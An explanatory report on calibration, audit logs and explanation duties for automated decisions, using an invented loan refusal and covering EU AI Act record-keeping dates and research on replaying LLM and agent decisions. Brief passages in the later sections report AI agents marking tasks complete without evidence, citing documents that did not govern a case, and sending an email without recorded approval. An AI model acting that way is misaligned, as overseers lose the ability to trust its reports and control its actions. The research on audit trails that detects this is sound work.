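# Calibration, audit logs and explanation duties for automated decisions in finance, medicine and law

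## What makes an automated decision calibrated, traceable and explained?

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions about people and organisations, or to help people make them. Banks use it to grant or refuse credit and to flag suspicious payments. Hospitals use it to select patients for treatment, and courts receive its output as evidence. Much of this software estimates a probability, such as the chance that a borrower will stop repaying or that a patient will have a heart attack, and an organisation acts once the probability passes a set level. Anyone checking such a decision will want to know whether the probability was right (calibration), where the decision came from (provenance) and why it came out as it did (explanation). Answering one of these questions does not settle the others.

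### A refused loan

The loan is invented. A lender uses a model that estimates the chance that an applicant will default, meaning fail to repay. The model combines three facts:

z = −3.0 + 2.0u + 0.6m − 0.1y

Here u is the share of available credit that the applicant uses, m is the number of missed payments in the past year, and y is the number of years in the current job. The result, z, is the log-odds of default, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to the probability of repayment. A higher z means a riskier loan. One applicant uses 60% of the available credit, missed one payment in the past year and has held the same job for four years.

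| Input | Applicant's value | Weight | Contribution to z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | | −3.0 |
| Share of credit used (u) | 0.6 | +2.0 | +1.2 |
| Missed payments (m) | 1 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Years in job (y) | 4 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| Total | | | −1.6 |

A log-odds of −1.6 corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^1.6), or 16.8%. The lender's cut-off for refusing a loan is 15%, so it refuses this one.

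The arithmetic is right, and anyone with the formula can repeat it. The reasons are also easy to state. Heavy use of credit added 1.2 to the score, and the missed payment added 0.6. Without the missed payment, the probability would have been 10.0% and the lender would have approved.

But the lender also ran a pilot in which it refused nobody. Of 1,000 people in the pilot with scores near 16.8%, 120 (12%) defaulted. Luck would seldom move the observed rate in a group of that size by more than about two percentage points, so the gap between the score and the default rate is real. A score that matched the pilot would have put this applicant at about 12%, under the cut-off, and the lender would have made the loan.

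That conclusion assumes that the lender meant 15% as a real risk of default, for example because loans riskier than that lose money. The lender might instead have picked 15% as a convenient cut-off on the model's own scale, knowing that the true default rate at that score was lower. It would then have to move the cut-off whenever it corrected the scores, and it would still refuse this applicant.

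The pilot must not refuse any applicants because a lender does not normally learn whether the people it turned away would have repaid. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) audited about 80,000 personal loans from a US online lender, but had repayment data only for people who received loans. The audit could therefore examine how the lender priced loans, but not whether it refused the right people.

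### Calibration

A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 20% of the cases given a 20% probability turn out positive. The invented model is miscalibrated around 16.8%, where it overstates the risk.

One applicant's outcome cannot show that the 16.8% estimate is wrong; that requires the outcomes of the other thousand people. As *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* points out, nobody can observe an individual's probability, only whether the event happened. If the lender had approved the loan, the applicant would have repaid or defaulted, and either outcome would have been compatible with the estimate.

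Calibration also depends on which people are grouped together. Coots and colleagues studied a lender that withheld its risk score, so they trained a substitute on the same inputs, leaving out race and gender as US lending law requires. The substitute's estimates matched observed defaults among White, Asian and Hispanic borrowers and among men, but were clearly too low for Black borrowers and slightly too high for women. So a corrected figure of 12% could be right on average for everyone with the applicant's score but wrong for some groups among them.

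A model can rank people well by risk and still be poorly calibrated. It ranks well when people who default mostly have higher scores than people who repay, even if its probabilities are all far too high. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar case in medicine, where researchers compared two models of ten-year heart and circulatory risk on two million British patients. The models ranked patients almost equally well, scoring 0.771 and 0.776 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, but the model that scored 0.776 overestimated risk. At the usual cut-off of 20%, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, against 110 for the well-calibrated model.

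The same thing happens in credit. In *CredWise* (2026), a study of software for assessing credit risk, a model's raw probabilities missed the observed default rates by about 29 percentage points on average. A standard correction cut the gap to about 6 points without changing the order of the applicants, so a lender that tested only the ranking would have missed the problem. Many developers in medicine test only the ranking. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of risk models for heart surgery, reports that studies of machine-learning models omit calibration more often than any other performance measure.

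### Provenance

*PROV-Overview* (Groth and Moreau, 2013) introduces the web standards for recording provenance, which it defines as information about the "entities, activities, and people involved in producing a piece of data or thing". For the refused loan, that means the credit file that supplied u and m, the date the lender fetched it, the version of the model with its four numbers, the 15% cut-off and whoever approved it.

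A log is the record of events that a system writes automatically as it runs. An audit trail joins logs to related documents so that a reviewer can follow one decision from input to outcome. A record is tamper-evident if its design lets a reader detect later changes, though it may not prevent them. The broader goal is traceability, which *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes as the ability to reconstruct which components, settings and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given time. Kroll (2021), in *Outlining Traceability*, asks for a broader account that covers how and why people built the system as well as how it worked.

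Suppose the missed payment belonged to somebody else with the same name. The applicant's score should then have been 10.0%. No calibration test would detect the error, because one mixed-up file among a thousand barely changes the totals. An explanation would not reveal it either, since "You missed a payment" would correctly describe the calculation even though the applicant had not missed one. Somebody has to trace m back to its source to find the error.

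Replaying a past decision means running it again from its record to see whether the output is the same. Replaying the refusal gives 16.8% every time, but the figure is still miscalibrated. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) finds that many existing logs hold enough to replay a decision but too little to judge whether the data were the right data or the model was fit for its purpose. A log with the applicant's inputs, the model version and the cut-off would pass a replay test even if it didn't mention the pilot.

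Brandes (2026) proposes a stricter standard in *Record Sufficiency*. A decision record is sufficient if it is true and if a reader who has only the record and the items it cites can do four things: explain the outcome, see the limits of what it may be relied on for, derive it again (or see why that is impossible) and challenge it. A sufficient record does not establish whether the decision was right. Software also cannot confirm that a record is sufficient, and a false record can pass all four automatic checks that Brandes wrote for decision records.

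### Explanation

An explanation is an account of why a decision came out as it did. The loan model is a short sum, so its explanation can be read from the table. Many models are not this readable, so developers use a separate method to compute a post-hoc explanation, which is one produced after the output. An explanation is faithful if it reports what determined the output. It is counterfactual if it states what change to the input would have changed the decision. The applicant's case has at least two counterfactual explanations. The lender would have approved the loan if the applicant had missed no payments, or if the applicant had been using 53% of their credit instead of 60%.

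All of these accounts take the model as given. Brandes draws on earlier work that distinguishes explanation, which describes how a decision came about, from justification, which gives reasons for accepting it. "You use too much of your credit" explains the refusal but does not justify refusing people with this score, and the pilot is evidence that the lender should not have refused them.

NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, the US standards institute's voluntary risk framework, instead distinguishes transparency, explainability and interpretability. Transparency shows what happened in a system, explainability shows how the system reached a decision, and interpretability shows why, including what the output means to the user. The framework also warns that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate or fair.

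Probabilities can also be calibrated without coming with reasons. A lender could predict the same chance of default for every applicant, using the average rate among its past borrowers. If that rate held steady, the predictions would be calibrated but would give no reason to treat one applicant differently from another.

### Software that decides and software that advises

So far the refusal has followed automatically from the score, as it did at the lender that Coots and colleagues audited, where software approved and priced loans with no human intervention. In other organisations, the software produces a figure and a person decides. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, count both arrangements as automated decision-making. However, the difference often determines which legal duties apply.

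In draft guidance of March 2026, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), sets out when a person's involvement is enough to make a software decision a human one. The person should review the decision while the review can still affect the outcome, be able to influence the decision, have the authority to change it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take the relevant facts into account. This has to happen in every case before the decision takes effect, so occasional spot checks are not enough. The ICO also tells organisations to record how the person was involved.

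A loan officer who sees "16.8%, refuse" and clicks to confirm would fail this test. An officer who reads the file, has the power to approve and sometimes uses it would probably pass, but would still be relying on an inflated figure. Human review can catch a missed payment that belongs to someone else, but it is a poor way to catch miscalibration, which shows only across many cases.

### The parties and what they need

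Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines two of the parties. The provider develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. A lender that buys its model from a software company is only the deployer, while one that builds its own is also the provider. The Act's main duties apply to high-risk AI systems, which include those used for credit scoring and recruitment. The affected person is the person the decision is about, here the applicant. A supervisor is a public authority that oversees the lender or the system, such as a banking regulator or a data protection authority. A court may have to rule on a dispute between any of these parties.

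Cobbe and colleagues argue that what a useful account should contain depends on who is owed it. They also argue that too much information, or information in the wrong form, can hide a process as effectively as secrecy. Giving everyone the whole audit trail would therefore not solve the problem.

The provider needs data on outcomes, like the figures from the pilot, to know that its probabilities are too high. Its engineers also want explanations for their own purposes, which *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) lists as debugging, choosing input variables and improving the training data.

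The deployer has to choose a cut-off and then answer for the results, often with evidence that another company holds. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (November 2026), Piernot and Ana Jankov observe that companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs but omit the model version, settings and thresholds. A lender with such logs could show that the applicant scored 16.8% but not which version of the model produced the score.

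*Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (Mansi, Karusala and Riedl, 2025) proposes testing whether an explanation helps the affected person take practical action and whether it helps them contest the decision. The applicant could act on the reasons by paying down debt, and could contest the missed payment if it was somebody else's. But the strongest argument against this refusal is the pilot, which no list of personal reasons would reveal. Cobbe and colleagues make a related objection to schemes that leave individuals to understand and challenge the models used on them, because the fault often lies outside the model, in the purpose it serves or the assumptions behind its use.

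A supervisor is better placed to find that kind of fault because it can ask for results across thousands of loans. Coots and colleagues compared borrowers who had been charged the same interest rate and found that Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women less often than men. That pattern suggests that the lender's own score was miscalibrated. A supervisor could look for such a pattern without the model, using only interest rates, repayment records and estimates of borrowers' race and gender.

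A court usually reviews one decision and needs to know what the lender did, on what grounds, and whether the record was made at the time, because reasons written later are suspect. Brandes cites the rule in US administrative law that judges review an agency's action on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. Mansi and colleagues note that lawyers challenging a decision may lack access to the system, or may get the raw data and be unable to make sense of it. They also cite research in which judges did not find counterfactual explanations intuitive, so the sentence that helps an applicant most ("with no missed payment, we would have approved") may be of little use at trial.

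## What records does the EU AI Act require, and from when?

The EU AI Act will require the provider of a credit-scoring model to document it, build it so that it logs events automatically, and tell lenders how accurate it is. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring. As of December 2026 they are law, but no provider has to meet them yet.

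The Act treats two groups of systems as high-risk. The first is systems for the uses listed in Annex III. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows that the listed uses in finance, medicine and law include assessing people's creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, sorting emergency patients by urgency, and helping judges research and apply the law. The credit-scoring entry excludes software that detects financial fraud. The second group is AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment under the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as many medical devices. The duties for this second group start on 2 August 2028.

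### Technical documentation

Under Article 11, the provider must write technical documentation before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. Annex IV lists what it must contain. For the invented loan model, the provider would have to record the version, the general logic (a weighted sum of three inputs), the reasons for the main design choices, the origin of the training data and how it tested the model. The people responsible must date and sign the test reports. The documentation must also describe later changes to the system and the plan for monitoring it after sale. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission has to produce.

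All of this describes the model in general. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) examines what a company would have to record for anyone to establish afterwards which part of an AI system caused a decision. The Annex IV item that deals most directly with a system's parts requires a description of how its software components feed into one another. Mahale observes that this produces a general diagram of the system, not an account of what the components did on one occasion. An investigator with the complete file on the loan model would know that it counts missed payments, but not whose missed payment it counted when it scored the applicant.

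### Automatic logs

That information would have to come from the logs. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to any of three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or may have changed substantially
- helping the provider monitor the system after sale
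- helping the deployer monitor the system in use

Article 12(3) sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. Those logs must show when each use started and ended, which reference database the system searched, which input data produced a match, and who verified the result. Credit scoring, which appears elsewhere in Annex III, has no such list, and no provision explicitly requires a lender's log to contain the applicant's inputs, the score, the model version or the cut-off.

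Mahale argues that the three purposes do not fill this gap, because each concerns the system as a whole. A lender could log the hourly number of applications, the average score and the refusal rate. It could use those figures to notice a sudden rise in refusals, but not to learn anything about an individual applicant.

Such a log might not satisfy Article 12, which also requires a level of traceability appropriate to the system's intended purpose. The purpose of a credit score is to help decide individual applications. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to Article 12, recommends logging each time the model produces an output, so that the provider can find the inputs behind unwanted behaviour. It also recommends unique identifiers for datasets and training runs. A lender with logs of that kind could find the refused application. If the lender kept only the thinner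 log, a supervisor would have to argue that it was inadequate for the system's purpose, because the supervisor could not point to a specific required item that was missing.

### The draft logging standards

EU product law often leaves technical detail to harmonised standards. Once the Commission publishes a reference to such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow the standard are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. A standard might therefore specify the missing log contents.

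The Act leaves the detail of logging to a technical standard. Mahale found that the Commission's June 2025 request for that standard (M/613), addressed to the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, calls for specifications covering all the elements of Article 12 but adds no log contents of its own.

CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft standard prEN 18229-1, covers how to choose which events to log, when to reconsider that choice, and how to store and protect the logs. It groups events under the purposes in Article 12. A separate part on remote biometric identification has headings that match the four items in Article 12(3). The draft applies to every sector and has no separate part for credit. Its introduction refers to requirements for determining which events to log, which suggests a method more than a fixed list. If so, two lenders could both follow the standard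 and keep different logs.

The draft also incorporates some or all of ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, into its own requirements. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard supplies the technical foundation and the European standard ties it to the Act, with an annex that matches its clauses to the legal requirements.

Neither standard was final in June 2026, when Smith reported that ISO/IEC 24970 was at the final-draft stage and prEN 18229-1 had gone out for comment. The comment period closed on 20 August. In September, Mahale found no harmonised standard for the Act in the Official Journal, so no provider could yet rely on the presumption of conformity. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027.

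### Accuracy, calibration and uncertainty

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout a system's life. The provider must state that level, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe known circumstances that could affect accuracy and, where appropriate, to report performance for particular groups and help the deployer interpret the output. Under Article 9(8), the provider must test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it set beforehand.

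None of these provisions mentions calibration or requires a system to report the uncertainty of an individual output. The closest phrase, "probabilistic thresholds", concerns the level a system must reach in testing. A provider could choose a calibration measure or some other measure for that test.

The provider of the loan model could therefore publish an accurate figure for how well the model ranks applicants and omit the pilot's evidence that its scores are too high. Two provisions would give a supervisor grounds to object. Annex IV requires the provider to explain why its metrics suit the system, and a ranking measure alone is hard to defend when lenders compare the score with a 15% cut-off. Article 13 requires enough transparency for deployers to interpret the output correctly, and a lender that reads a score of 16.8% as the real chance of default has misread it. The provider could reply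 that it sold a ranking tool and told its customers to choose cut-offs from their own data, and the Act does not settle whether that reply is sufficient.

Annex IV also requires accuracy figures for the specific groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used. These figures could reveal errors like those Coots and colleagues found for Black borrowers, if the chosen metric is sensitive to miscalibration. A metric that measures only how well the system ranks people within each group might miss them.

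Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, which may also produce evidence about calibration after sale. For a credit model, the most useful data are repayments. The lender holds these, so the provider would depend on lenders to learn that the model's probabilities had drifted.

### Keeping the records and handing them over

The provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market (Article 18). Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise (Articles 19 and 26(6)). Mahale points out that a system's documentation can last twenty times as long as its logs.

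An applicant who challenged the refusal after seven months might find the documentation intact but the log gone, which would make it hard to prove that the missed payment belonged to somebody else. Six months is only the minimum, and a supervisor could argue that a loan lasting several years calls for longer. Financial institutions under EU governance rules must also keep these logs as part of the records that financial law already requires. Mahale cautions that those records were not designed for tracing the cause of an automated decision.

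The words "under their control" also matter, because the provider may hold no logs if the lender runs the model on its own computers. If the decision passes through several outside services, each may hold only some of the logs, and no one may have the complete set.

Under Article 21, an authority that gives reasons can demand the provider's documentation and access to the logs that the provider controls. For lenders, the authority is normally their financial supervisor. Article 74 adds full access to the data used to train and test the system. The authority can see the source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance and has found other checks insufficient. It cannot use these powers to recover an input that the system never logged.

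### Serious incidents

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, in most cases within 15 days of learning of them. The provider must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action (Article 73(6)). It must tell the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. For instance, if a hospital's triage software had contributed to a death, the provider would have to tell the authorities before retraining the model in a way that could obscure the fault.

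A serious incident can be a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights. One mistaken loan refusal would rarely qualify, but a pattern of refusals that broke discrimination law might. Mahale notes that Article 73(6) comes closest to requiring an inquiry into causes, but it does not specify a record on which to base one.

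### The new dates

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July and in force since 27 July, postponed Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain most of the record-keeping duties. The table gives the formal start dates for credit scoring.

| Provision | Duty | Who owes it | Formal start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 11, Annex IV | Write technical documentation | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
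| Article 12 | Build in automatic logging | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 13 and 15 | Give instructions and state accuracy | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 18 | Keep documentation for ten years | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 19 and 26(6) | Keep logs for at least six months | Provider and deployer | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 21 | Give authorities documents and logs | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
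| Article 73(6) | Investigate serious incidents | Provider | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 86 | Explain a decision to the affected person | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |

According to the regulation's preamble, the rules were delayed because standards, official guidance and the national authorities meant to supervise the system were late, and keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs by more than the benefits of keeping it. The preamble also describes the changes as compatible with the same level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights.

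### A right to an explanation without a log?

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems. It is in Chapter IX, which the amendment did not postpone. On Mahale's reading, this means that for sixteen months a refused applicant can demand an explanation, but Article 12 does not require anyone to have kept logs that could support one. Other laws, including data protection and financial rules, may still require some records.

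The Act's text supports Mahale on the date. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the consolidated Articles 111 and 113, under which the Act applies from 2 August 2026 with a list of exceptions that does not include Article 86.

But the right in Article 86 covers only decisions based on a "high-risk AI system listed in Annex III". Article 6, in Section 1 of Chapter III, makes those systems high-risk, and the amendment postponed that article too, except for a paragraph about guidelines. The Act's list of definitions has no separate entry for "high-risk". Being listed in Annex III is not enough to make a system high-risk, because Article 6(3) exempts some listed systems that do not materially influence decisions. Arguably, then, no Annex III system is legally high-risk yet, in which case Article 86 would not yet apply to any system.

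A reasonable reply is that the legislators wrote a detailed list of exceptions and could have included Article 86. The exemption in Article 6(3) is also never available to systems that profile people, as credit scoring typically does, so nobody needs Article 6 to work out how the loan model will be classified.

Article 111(2) is harder to overcome. For high-risk systems on the market or in service before the Chapter III date, 2 December 2027, the Act applies to operators only if the systems undergo significant design changes from that date onwards. "Operator" includes the deployer, who owes the explanation. Every credit-scoring system in use today entered service before that date, so on a plain reading its lender owes nothing under Article 86 for now. Article 111 exempts the lender if "high-risk" already has legal force, and otherwise Article 86 has no systems to apply to. The same reasoning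 weakens the duty to investigate serious incidents.

A court could still read Article 111 more narrowly. It refers to "the date of application of Chapter III" as if there were only one, although parts of that chapter have applied since August 2025. The amendment's preamble describes the exemption as time for providers to adapt, and it discusses certification and design but not the rights of affected people. Mahale is right about the formal dates, but an applicant refused in December 2026 would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone.

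### Older systems and the case against the delay

A lender that put its model into service before December 2027 can keep using it without these duties for as long as the design stays substantially the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but private lenders have no final deadline. According to the preamble, the relevant date for this exemption is when the first unit of a given type and model reached the market. The provider of the loan model could therefore sell it unchanged to a new lender in 2029, and it would still be exempt.

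Correcting the model's scores to match the pilot would make them more accurate, but the correction might count as a significant design change, which would trigger every duty at once. The amendment does not settle whether it would, so a provider that wanted to avoid the paperwork would have a reason to leave the scores uncorrected.

The exemption also makes the delay more harmful than sixteen months without logs, because every system launched in those months can claim it and may keep it for years. For people subject to credit decisions, this is a more serious objection than the mismatch between Articles 12 and 86, which may have little practical effect if Article 111 means what it appears to mean.

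The official reasons also justify postponing some duties better than others. Without a standard, a provider can't be sure which accuracy metric will satisfy a supervisor, but it can still date and sign a test report or keep its existing logs for six months. The legislators could have brought in these simpler duties on time. However, the duties depend on one another, since Article 19 concerns the logs that Article 12 requires, and even a simple duty has little effect if no authority is ready to enforce it.

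The new dates apply even if the standards are late. Under the preamble, the Commission should have supporting measures ready "in due time". The Commission's guidance on monitoring AI systems after sale is due by 2 September 2027, three months before providers of credit-scoring systems must comply.

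## What must be logged so that a decision can be reconstructed?

The EU AI Act doesn't list what a credit-scoring log must contain, so a lender has to work out what to record from the questions people may ask later. For a simple model like the invented one, a single entry per application is enough to answer most of them. Systems that chain language-model calls, searches and other software need much more detailed logs.

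### A log entry for the refused loan

Suppose the lender refused the applicant on 3 December 2026. The table shows each field in the full log entry and the question that nobody could answer without it.

| Field | Value | Question left open without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 December 2026, 10:42 | Which data and rules applied at that moment? |
| Input values | u = 0.6, m = 1, y = 4 | Which facts did the model use? |
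| Data sources | u and m: credit bureau file 7731, fetched 1 December; y: application form | Whose missed payment was it? |
| Model version | 2.3 | Which formula produced the score? |
| Raw score | z = −1.6 (16.8%) | Does a replay match the original? |
| Recalibration | None | Did the lender correct the score before using it? |
| Cut-off | 15%, credit policy version 8 | Why did 16.8% lead to a refusal? |
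| Output | Refuse | What did the software recommend? |
| Human reviewer | None | Did a person consider the case? |
| Override | None | Did the final decision differ from the software's output? |

The entry must record both the input values and a pointer to their source. If the bureau corrected file 7731 a week later, a reviewer with only the pointer would find no missed payment, compute a score of 10.0% and conclude that the software had malfunctioned. The values alone would not show whose missed payment it was.

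The log should include the raw score, even though anyone with the inputs and the model version can recompute it, because a replayed score must be checked against the original. The recorded decision isn't enough for this check, since any score above 15% produces "refuse". A stored score can also expose an error in another field. If the log recorded version 2.3 while the server was still running 2.2, the replayed score would probably differ from the stored one.

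The log needs a separate field and version number for the recalibration because the lender may revise it as new repayments come in. Suppose the lender introduces a recalibration in January that lowers a probability of 16.8% to 12%. If the log holds only final probabilities, a reviewer comparing identical applicants from December and January cannot tell whether the model or the recalibration changed.

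"None" in the reviewer field also means something different from a blank. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) discusses a case in which an AI system sent an email that needed prior approval. The system's log listed no approval, and a storage migration had destroyed the server's log for that hour. The paper classifies the case as "undecidable" rather than a "violation" because an approval might have existed even though no record survived. Similarly, a blank reviewer field would not prove that no loan officer had looked at the application.

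In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) argues that a record can establish a legal finding only if it classifies events in legal terms and includes the relation on which the finding depends. To show that a loan officer could have intervened, the log must record the officer's approval powers, when the officer opened the file and when the refusal took effect. The officer's name alone would not prove that the review was meaningful. Janssen presents the two requirements as a minimum because a false record could also meet them. A planned experiment, in which experts would try to reach findings from less and more detailed records, has no results yet.

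Ordinary logs can omit much of what the table lists. *Brain API* (2026) tested two kinds of record against six questions an auditor might ask. A full decision record contained the answers to all six, while the log of a conventional checker, which accepts or rejects one request at a time, contained the answers to two. The comparison favours the fuller record, because two of the questions concern alternatives that such a checker never sees. Still, the loan entry has the same gap, since it would not show whether the lender had also considered offering a smaller loan.

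### Tracing the missed payment with PROV

The PROV standards from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) link entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing, such as a credit file, a model version or a score. An activity happens over time and uses or generates entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program that has some responsibility for what happened.

To find out whose payment the model counted, a reviewer would start at the refusal and follow the links backwards:

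1. The refusal is an entity. The activity that generated it compared the score with the cut-off.
2. The scoring run generated the score, using model version 2.3 and the value m = 1.
3. A lookup generated that value, using credit file 7731.
4. The agent for the lookup was the bureau's matching program, which acted on behalf of the bureau.

If the matching program had compared only names, the reviewer would have a likely cause of the error. Once the bureau corrects file 7731, the lender can also follow the links forwards to find every other decision that used it, which would be slow if the log entries weren't linked.

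A PROV graph does not show whether the lender should have used the file, and it would look the same if the law had barred that use. Janssen points out that provenance models record that one thing was derived from another but lack the legal categories needed for a finding.

### Why a replay can give a different answer

The loan model is four numbers and some arithmetic, so the lender can keep it indefinitely and repeat any score exactly, provided it also kept the inputs. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) distinguishes a live rerun, which uses current data, from a controlled replay, which uses frozen data. If the lender fetches the inputs again, it is doing a live rerun of the refusal, which shows what it would decide today.

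A replay also needs the old model. If the lender rents its model and the supplier withdraws the old version, the log will still identify it, but nobody will be able to run it. The lender can reduce this risk only in advance, for example with a contract that requires the supplier to keep old versions available.

Language models add randomness as they write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible token, and the software normally uses these probabilities to draw one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at zero the software always takes the most probable token. At higher temperatures, storing the seed, which is the random-number generator's starting value, lets the software repeat the same draws.

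Neither measure guarantees the same text, because a server processes many customers' requests together in batches. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, and it can change the order in which numbers are added. That order can change the total, because computers round intermediate results. With three significant figures, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because each sum rounds back down, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. A tiny difference can then change which of two almost equally probable tokens is chosen, and the rest of the text may diverge. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls random sampling but does not remove this numerical variation.

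In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab sent one model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affected the order of additions, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the fix increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42.

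A lender that runs its own model could accept that drawback, but a customer of a shared service usually can't make the provider accept it. Reproducing an output exactly would also require the same hardware and software. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that changing the number or version of the processors could change a model's answers. The problem was worst in models that reason at length before answering, where a small early difference can change everything that follows.

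Some suppliers help customers notice such changes. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI warns that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs over time, and it provides a seed setting and a "system fingerprint" to help track changes. The log should record both the seed and the fingerprint. A new fingerprint might explain why a replay failed, but it would not restore the old system.

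How much output varies depends heavily on the model and the task. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) tested older models at temperature zero and found that GPT-4o mini's output differed about a quarter of the time and Llama 3.1 8B's less than a tenth. *LLM Output Drift* (2025) found that models about the size of Llama 3.1 8B were completely consistent on financial tasks at temperature zero. At a temperature of 0.2, they still wrote the same database queries each time, but their output on tasks that involved retrieving documents was only 25% to 75% consistent.

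### Systems that search and use tools

An AI agent is a system in which a language model's output determines the next step, such as searching a database or calling another program (a tool). PROV uses "agent" in a different sense. Freezing the data is harder for AI agents because, in a replay, the system may make a request that it did not make the first time and that therefore has no stored reply.

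Such systems can also reach the same decision by different routes. In July 2026, *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times each on 100 invented cases involving suspicious transactions and faulty financial data.

| Average share of runs matching the most common result for a case | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
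| Names and order of tools | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Names, order, inputs and results of tools | 51.5% | 45.0% |

In one case, all three Claude runs called the same four tools in the same order and then referred the problem to a person. But one run searched for earlier fixes with a different phrase and found nothing, while the other two found a record of 50 similar cases. The three runs would look identical in a log that recorded only tool names, so a log also needs each tool's inputs and results. Nobody checked which variations mattered, so the figures are not error rates.

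Agreement between repeated runs can also hide gaps in the log. In a second experiment, Khatchadourian deleted tool calls from the records of 48 runs by two small models. Agreement stayed perfect because the same calls were missing each time. A check for required tools detected only half of the damaged records, while comparison with a second record, written by the program that carried out the calls, detected them all.

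Logging software can introduce errors. In the experiments behind *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian found that some logs recorded a temperature of zero although the software had never sent that setting to the model. When the software could not find a valid decision in the model's answer, it filled in a default such as "investigate", and the log did not distinguish these defaults from real decisions. A log should therefore record the settings actually sent and keep the model's original answer beside the decision extracted from it.

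### Why that model was in use

Logs of individual runs don't show why a particular model was in use. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* proposes recording events throughout a model's life, from the collection of training data through testing and deployment to incidents. Each event has an identifier, a time, an actor and a type, plus identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment involved.

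The design also treats human decisions as events. These include approvals, risk waivers (permitted exceptions to a normal control) and attestations (formal statements, for instance that the training data were properly licensed). Each event records the person responsible, their reasons and the scope of the decision.

With such a trail, someone investigating the refused loan could look up version 2.3 and see who approved it, which test results the approval was based on, and whether anyone had waived a calibration check. If the pilot appeared in the trail before the approval, the investigator would know that the lender had evidence of inflated scores when it put the model into service.

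Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian built a small working version but did not measure whether it helps investigators. They also caution that an audit trail records the order of events but does not establish that one caused another.

Salas (2026), in *Correct Is Not Governed*, divides what such records should establish into three parts:

- **Decision provenance** identifies the rules and facts that actually governed a decision, as distinct from documents the system merely found. For the loan, this would be version 8 of the credit policy and not an old draft.
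- **Execution provenance** ties each task to independent evidence that someone or something completed it. An AI agent's statement that it had verified the applicant's identity would not be enough.
- **Change provenance** records which earlier work depended on a rule or fact that has since changed, such as every decision that used file 7731.

Salas tested software built on these ideas in small, invented exercises. An ordinary system that retrieved documents and acted on them chose the right action in all 15 runs, but in six of them it cited documents that did not govern the case. Salas's system made no such errors when it checked documents only after the model had signalled a need, but it made two such errors when it checked them in every run. In another exercise, the ordinary system marked its work complete in all three runs although evidence for one task was missing, while Salas's system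 kept the task open.

The third exercise changed a privacy rule after the work was done. Both systems updated their work. The ordinary system had no records of what depended on the rule, so it repeated all six tasks in each of three runs, a total of 18, compared with only three for Salas's system.

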